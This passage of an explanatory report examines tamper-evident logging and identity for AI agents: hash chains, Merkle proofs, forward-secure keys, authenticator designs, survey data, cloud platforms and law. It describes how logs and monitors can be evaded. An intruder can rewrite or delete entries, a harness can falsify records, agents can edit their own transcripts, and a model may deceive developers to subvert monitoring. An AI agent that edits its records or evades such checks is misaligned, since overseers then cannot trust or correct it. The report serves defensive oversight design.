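The text of entries 3 and 4 is the same as before, but their values change because each value depends on the one before it. If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 30d8 where the log has a94b.

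But the forger can recompute the chain. Replacing the last three values takes a fraction of a second and leaves the altered log consistent. If the log service signs the values, the forger also needs the signing key, which the company has. The only reliable sign of the change is that the log now ends in c66e instead of 5d37, and this is evidence only if somebody outside the forger's control kept the old value. Detecting deletions from the end also requires that saved value, because the first three entries form a valid chain by themselves.

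*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' requests on a separate machine, therefore lets operators save the latest hash elsewhere, such as in storage that blocks deletion. According to the paper, without such a copy nobody could detect a privileged user rewriting the whole log. The design also numbers log entries so that its checking program can tell a missing entry from an altered one. The hashes cover a fingerprint of any private content rather than the content itself, so the operator can later erase personal data without breaking the chain.

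How often the company sends out the latest value also matters. If it does so every hour on the hour, someone who breaks in at 14:40 can still rewrite everything since 14:00.

The outside holder must also be independent of whoever might want to change the log. Another team's server may be enough for a company that worries only about A, but not for a customer who suspects the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator controls it. Its design records hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold, though the paper says a timestamping service or a public log could serve a similar purpose.

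Sometimes an outside party already has records that can be used to check the ledger. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls to the model, and each matched the ledger exactly. A company that rewrote its own ledger could not have changed those copies. The comparison would give a customer little extra assurance if the company running the agent also provided the model.

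A witness can't correct a record that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues gave the coding harness aider a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them, but comparing the records with the ledger exposed the falsification every time.

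*Auditable Agents* grades the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the existing approaches it surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Delay is probably not the main obstacle, since checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in its tests. But the scale doesn't cover who writes the log, so Aider's false records would have reached the third level.

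### Proving that one entry is in a large log

Suppose a customer holds the latest value of the chain and wants proof that the log contains A's push at 14:12. To connect the push to that value, the customer would need every later entry, or at least a hash of each. For a log with a million entries, this could mean a lot of data, including details of other customers' work.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the log service hashes each one, then combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into one value and those of entries 3 and 4 into another. It then combines these two values into a single hash called the root, which the customer holds.

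To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the service sends the customer the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The customer hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, and combines that with the remaining hash. If the final hash equals the root, entry 3 is in the log. The customer needs only two hashes and never sees the other entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so an inclusion proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The same proof with an ordinary chain could require over a million hashes, or about 33 megabytes.

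As the log grows, its root changes. A short consistency proof lets someone who holds yesterday's root check that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. The company could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different customers, so customers also need to compare the roots they receive.

Logs built on Merkle trees already work at a very large scale. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Merkle trees protect billions of certificates in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The paper also cites a result by Crosby and Wallach, who needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. A company's log of agent actions would rarely be that large.

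### Destroying old signing keys

If the log service uses one signing key for years, someone who steals it can forge entries from any date in that period. Forward security protects the older entries by changing the key regularly and destroying each old one.

In a simple version, the service starts the day with a secret key, K(1), and uses it to compute a check value for each log entry. After an hour, it applies a hash function, H, to get K(2) = H(K(1)), destroys K(1), and uses K(2) for the next hour. Hash functions are practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out K(1) from K(2). A trusted outside party keeps a copy of K(1), from which it can derive all the later keys and check the whole log.

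An intruder who takes over the service in the eighth hour and finds K(8) can compute K(9) and forge any later entry, but can't produce a valid check value for an entry from the first seven hours. If an earlier entry records how the intruder got in, changing it will leave evidence. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with applying this idea to logs on machines that an attacker might later control.

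When the same key both creates and checks log entries, the outside party that checks the log can also forge entries. Forward-secure signatures solve this by signing entries with a private key that changes over time and checking them with a public key that stays the same. Anyone can then verify the log without being able to add to it.

All of this depends on destroying every copy of the old keys. An intruder who found a backup of the machine from the first hour would have K(1) and could forge the whole day's entries. Forward security also doesn't protect entries made after the break-in. It doesn't stop an intruder from deleting the whole log either, so the company still needs a copy or a recent hash held elsewhere.

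### Action records in the Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design combines most of these measures. The authenticator has to sign every request that uses one of A's credentials, so it can record those requests without monitoring the rest of the machine. For each request it signs or refuses, it records the agent, the person whose mandate applies, the action, the target and the decision. If it refuses, it also records the reason, such as a wrong destination or an action outside the mandate.

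The evidence key that signs these records changes at regular intervals, and nobody can recover the old versions, which gives the records forward security. This key is separate from A's credential keys, so A can't pass off a signature it obtains for a push as one on a log entry.

The records form a hash chain, and each signed request to a service carries the chain's latest value. If A pushes to the code host at 14:12, the code host receives a value that depends on everything the authenticator had recorded up to then. Anyone who later rewrote those records would also have to change the code host's copy of the value to avoid detection. The authenticator also regularly registers the latest value with a transparency service, which returns a signed receipt and makes later deletion detectable. This second copy is useful because a code host may not keep the values, or may be unwilling to hand them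 over in a dispute.

Some actions, such as editing a local file, involve no credential, so they don't pass through the authenticator. The harness can report them, but the record labels them "runtime-reported", so an auditor can give them less weight.

An intruder could also try to avoid the records by switching the authenticator off. The authenticator therefore sends a signed heartbeat, a regular message confirming that it is running. If it sends one every minute and none arrives between 14:20 and 14:31, an auditor would know that the record has an 11-minute gap, but not what happened during it. A sleeping laptop could leave the same gap, so on developers' machines the company would have to investigate many harmless gaps or compare them with the times when each machine was off.

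Ganesan calls the records tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, since an administrator can stop the authenticator but can't hide that it stopped. Nobody has tested how well the records survive an attack. The records show what the authenticator approved but not whether the service carried it out, so the company would have to ask the code host whether the push succeeded.

### The session log in Managed Agents

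Anthropic's hosted service takes a simpler approach and keeps its append-only session log outside both the sandbox and the harness. This is mainly meant to let sessions survive a failure, but it also protects the record from the agent, because the sandbox contains no log file for the code that Claude runs there to edit. The coding agents that Li and colleagues examined, by contrast, could modify their own transcripts.

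The harness still writes the events, so if it leaves something out, as SWE-agent did, the log will be incomplete. Anthropic's description doesn't mention signatures, a hash chain or an outside witness, so the log would be at the second of the four levels in *Auditable Agents*. Ganesan's design would be at the highest level, but it hasn't been built, while customers already use Anthropic's.

The session log is probably good enough for supervising A if the company also keeps the guard's log. The session log is weaker evidence in a dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic runs the harness, stores the log and provides the model. A customer in such a dispute would want records from a service Anthropic doesn't control, such as the code host.

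### What a valid log can't establish

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, but it may still be missing events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

Zhao proves that no amount of sealing can reveal an action the harness left out of the log. Suppose A made three permitted pushes and a fourth that broke the rules, and the harness left out the fourth. The log would be the same as if A had made only the three permitted pushes, and its signatures and hashes would be equally valid. An auditor who has only this log can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule that concludes "every push was permitted" will sometimes be wrong.

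It is easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it never did. One genuine record of a forbidden push is enough to show a violation. To show that there were none, the company needs an independent record that would have captured every push, such as the log of a guard that A can't bypass. Likewise, a missing entry is evidence only if the log is otherwise complete. In Zhao's case, the firm lost an hour of its permission records when it moved them to new storage, so nobody could tell whether a person had approved an email sent in that hour.

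A second record may show that something is missing without showing who was responsible. In another part of the same case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail system delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question open until other evidence identifies the sender, and recommends that the mail system record which program sent each message.

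Keeping the log intact also doesn't make an entry true if the agent acted under a stolen identity. If A pushes to the website with B's token, a Merkle proof will show that the entry naming B is in the log, and an outside witness will confirm that nobody has changed it. Adding more log writers doesn't help if they all identify the sender by the same token.

The company needs a record that doesn't depend on the token. The guard could log the container each request came from, so the log would show A's container next to B's name. The company could also check the transcript that the harness wrote for B. If the transcript contains no push at that time, somebody else may have used B's token, or the harness may have failed to record what B did.

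## How widely are these protections used and required?

The company can use the guard's log to tell A from B only if it has given them separate identities. In surveys from 2026, about a third of organisations report doing this, and much of the software that connects agents to other services is still designed to use a long-lived key.

### The keys that agents' tools ask for

Ganesan supports his case for a new design with figures from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a blog post that the security company Astrix published on 15 October 2025. Astrix analyzed 5,205 MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. It searched GitHub for projects that looked like MCP servers and downloaded each one's README, the file that explains what a project does and how to set it up. A language model then read the files and recorded which credentials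 each server used and how the server received them.

About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among the servers that used API keys, 79% took the key from an environment variable.

Astrix downloaded 5,205 repositories, but Skverer mentions that about 30% turned out not to be real servers, which would leave a sample of roughly 3,600. The model also couldn't tell what kind of credential 26.4% of the servers used. Even if all of those used OAuth, its share would be about 35%, well below 53%, so the main finding would still hold. Skverer gives no error rate for the servers the model did classify.

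A README also shows only how a developer expected people to set up the server, and a careful company could run it behind a broker. The figures are more than a year old, which is a long time for software this new.

Astrix released a free tool with the analysis. When a server starts, the tool fetches its key from a vault and passes it to the server as an environment variable. The key is still in the server's environment and memory, so Skverer's claim that this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine goes too far. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't reduce what a key can access or how long it stays valid.

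### What organisations report

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) presents a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The survey asked how an agent's identity usually appears when the agent acts. Respondents could give several answers:

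| Identity the agent uses | Organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

These add up to 174%, so many organisations must use more than one method. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it doesn't establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity. A company with 100 properly identified agents and one old script on a shared account would appear in both groups. The share of agents that have their own identity could therefore be higher or lower than the 36%.

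The summary also makes one result sound worse than it was. According to it, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the detailed results, 32% could do so "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, probably including some who could do so fairly well. On another question, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

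The answers about replacing credentials are perhaps more informative, because people have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance. A third of the respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and another 9% said it rarely or never did. Only 20% reported replacing them continuously or after each use.

A much larger survey by Postman, which makes tools for building APIs, produced a similar figure for separate identities. It questioned nearly 9,000 developers, software architects and executives. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about a third of the companies give every agent its own identity. Three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten had not worked out how agents' credentials should work. Only 9% had a process for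 retiring an agent, so credentials may well keep working after the agents that used them are gone.

In Postman's survey, companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better organised in most ways and more likely to give each agent an identity. Yet 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. Pogorelec attributes the difference to the larger number of agents they run. That is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation, and executives and directors, who may not know what their developers do, made up a larger share of respondents from the first group.

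Self-reports show what people believe about their systems, and those beliefs can be wrong. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, commissioned by the security company Cequence. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. The 33% is also self-reported, so an auditor who inspected the actual accounts might find a lower figure.

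Data from the systems themselves avoid this problem. Nudge Security, which sells software for finding the AI tools a company's employees use, analysed its customers' environments. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and more than half had them on at least two platforms. Some platforms gave an agent its own account, but often the agent used the access of the employee who had set it up, so the logs showed the employee. Markovic adds that such an agent may keep its access when that employee changes jobs. This confirms that agents commonly use employees' access among Nudge Security's customers, but the article doesn't give the share of agents that do.

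### Agent identities from the large cloud platforms

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all now offer services that give each agent its own identity, which should make separate identities easier to adopt. The services differ in who holds the credential and in how much of it the agent's code can reach:

| Platform | Who holds the credential | Are tokens tied to a key? | Can the agent's code get a usable credential? |
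|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | The agent's environment for its own identity, and a vault for outside services | By default for Google's own services | Usually, except behind a gateway |
| Microsoft | A template shared by agents of the same kind, normally through a separate container | Only with extra setup | Yes, unless the separate container makes the call |
| Amazon | A vault for outside services | Not when the credential is an API key | Yes, for stored API keys |

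By default, an agent's tokens for Google's services work only in its own environment, because Google ties them to the agent's certificate. Google Cloud lets developers turn this protection off, for example so that agents can share a token, but advises strongly against turning it off.

The private key is less well protected from the agent. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, on Cloud Run, one of the services for deploying agents, the certificate and private key are files in the agent's own container. If A's harness ran the model's commands in that container, the commands could read the key as well as the token. The tokens that Cloud Run agents use to call each other are also unbound by default, although Google's standard Python libraries request bound ones when a certificate is present. Two agents on the same platform may therefore be protected differently, depending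 on how their developers wrote the call.

Google's auth manager is a vault that stores credentials for services outside Google, such as GitHub. When the agent calls a tool, the vault returns the API key or token to the agent, and Google's agent software attaches it to the request, according to Google Cloud's *Auth manager overview*. This keeps the credential out of the program's code and could keep it out of the model's context, but the credential still enters the agent's process. To hide users' credentials from the agent, a company must combine the identity service with two other products, Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise. The credential then stays encrypted until it reaches the gateway, which acts as a credential broker. Google Cloud states that the agent can never access the raw credential in this setup.

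Deleting an agent in Google's service doesn't delete the permissions that administrators gave the agent, so they have to remove these themselves. The leftover permissions are inactive, but they clutter the rules that somebody has to review.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which the company's *What's new in Agent ID* describes as generally available, uses a different design. An agent's identity has no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent created from it. In an example from Microsoft, a company creates one blueprint for its sales assistants and a separate identity for each team's assistant. An administrator can then disable one assistant or all of them at once.

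This makes each agent's actions traceable, but it also makes the blueprint's credential much more valuable than any one agent's. According to Microsoft's documentation, the blueprint is authorised to impersonate its agents. If A and B came from the same blueprint, anyone who stole its credential could act as either, and those actions would be logged under the wrong agent's name. Separate blueprints for A and B would limit the damage.

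Microsoft recommends keeping the credential in a second container next to the agent. Its *Authentication with the Auth SDK (sidecar)* describes two ways to use that container. The agent can request a token from the container and make the call itself, or it can have the container make the call. Only the second keeps the token out of the agent's process. The documentation presents both as ordinary options, so a company that wants the stronger protection has to choose it. The container also answers any program on its local network, which is a reason not to put A and B on the same network.

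The tokens are bearer tokens unless the developer sets up signed requests. According to Microsoft's *Scenario* page on signed requests, the developer has to create a key pair and the receiving service has to support the method. The private key stays with the developer's application, so it has to be kept out of reach of the model's commands, like any other key.

According to AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications*, Amazon's AgentCore Identity service treats agents' identities as workload identities with some additions, and manages the agents' access to both AWS and other companies' services. The service's vault releases a stored credential only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it, according to AWS's *Identity terminology*. One agent therefore shouldn't be able to get another agent's credentials, or use one user's credentials when it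 is working for someone else.

AWS's vault doesn't keep an agent's credentials from the agent. A program that presents the agent's identity token can retrieve the stored API key, according to AWS's developer reference page *GetResourceApiKey*. A company that depends on key-bound tokens should ask AWS whether the identity token is bound to a key.

All three services let the company know which agent a credential belongs to. This would be an improvement for the surveyed organisations that use shared accounts. But to keep an agent's credentials from that agent's code, the company would still have to set up a separate sandbox or a gateway.

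### Standards and official guidance

Some of the internet standards these services rely on were finished years ago, including OAuth's token exchange and its two methods for tying tokens to keys. The documents that explain how to apply them to AI agents are mostly drafts or advice.

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project in 2026 on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. It published a concept paper for comment in February. A concept paper contains no requirements, and the guides this center usually produces are voluntary. In April, Kurtz and Krawiecka took the project as a sign that authoritative US standards were on the way.

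The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, is developing ways for programs to identify themselves across different organisations' systems. SPIFFE's newer key-bound identity document is based on the group's token format, which was still a draft in early 2026. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues on agent authentication is also still a draft. Companies can build on these drafts, but writing one into a long contract is risky because an IETF draft expires after six months unless its writers renew it, and it can change considerably before it becomes a standard.

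The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper argues that existing standards work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation, but less well when agents cross between organisations or hand work to other agents. It recommends delegating authority to agents rather than letting them impersonate users, but sets no requirements for products to comply with.

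In May 2026, government cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gave more direct advice in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographically protected identity and short-lived credentials, and that a person approve actions with serious consequences. The guidance isn't binding, but after an incident, a company that had ignored it might find that hard to explain.

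MCP's own specification probably has the most direct effect on agents' tools, because developers have to follow it for their software to work together. It is a published specification rather than a draft. Its authorization section uses OAuth but makes authorization optional. The November 2025 version applies that section to servers that agents reach over the web, while servers on the user's own machine are supposed to get their credentials from the environment. Many developers were following this recommendation, which probably helps explain why Astrix found so many keys in environment variables.

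For servers on the web, the MCP specification requires a client to name the service it wants a token for, so that other services can reject the token. Ganesan objects that the tokens are still bearer tokens by default, and that the specification doesn't cover where the client should keep its keys. A client could therefore comply fully and still store its credentials in a file that the agent can read.

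Compliance is also uneven. *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, a set of notes from a Microsoft project, records two ways the company's login system departed from the specification after May 2026. First, the system ignored the field that names the intended service and inferred the service from the requested permissions. This probably does little harm, because its tokens still named a recipient. Second, the system left out a field that tells clients about a protection for the login process. Strict clients, including Claude Code, refused to continue without it, so developers had to add the field themselves. The clients were right to refuse, because accepting a missing protection gives vendors little reason to add it.

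### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems but gives little detail on how to protect the logs. These systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

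The Act doesn't require hash chains, signatures, an outside witness or a log writer independent of the system, so a transcript written by an agent's harness could probably satisfy the logging rules. It lists what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, and that list includes who checked each result. It doesn't mention credentials for agents. High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour through security flaws, and a regulator could interpret this general rule as a ban on leaving a signing key where an agent can read it.

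These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Kurtz and Krawiecka still gave in April. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on one in May 2026. Under their agreement, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because fixing billing software isn't among the uses the Act lists.

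California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights and manage the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious case of an agent forging credentials might meet this definition. The law does not specify how a developer should issue, store or limit an agent's credentials.

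New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and requires them to report an incident within 72 hours. It does not address agents' credentials either.

Kurtz and Krawiecka blame such gaps partly on legislators who don't understand how identity systems work, and partly on technology changing faster than the law. They have a point, but some of the omissions are sensible, because a law that named a particular token format would soon be out of date. A law could still require a result without prescribing the method. For example, it could require that a developer be able to establish which agent took an action.

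For now, the closest thing to a binding rule may be a developer's own written commitment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and allows the state to seek penalties if they don't. If a developer promised in its framework to keep signing keys away from its agents, the state could enforce that promise.
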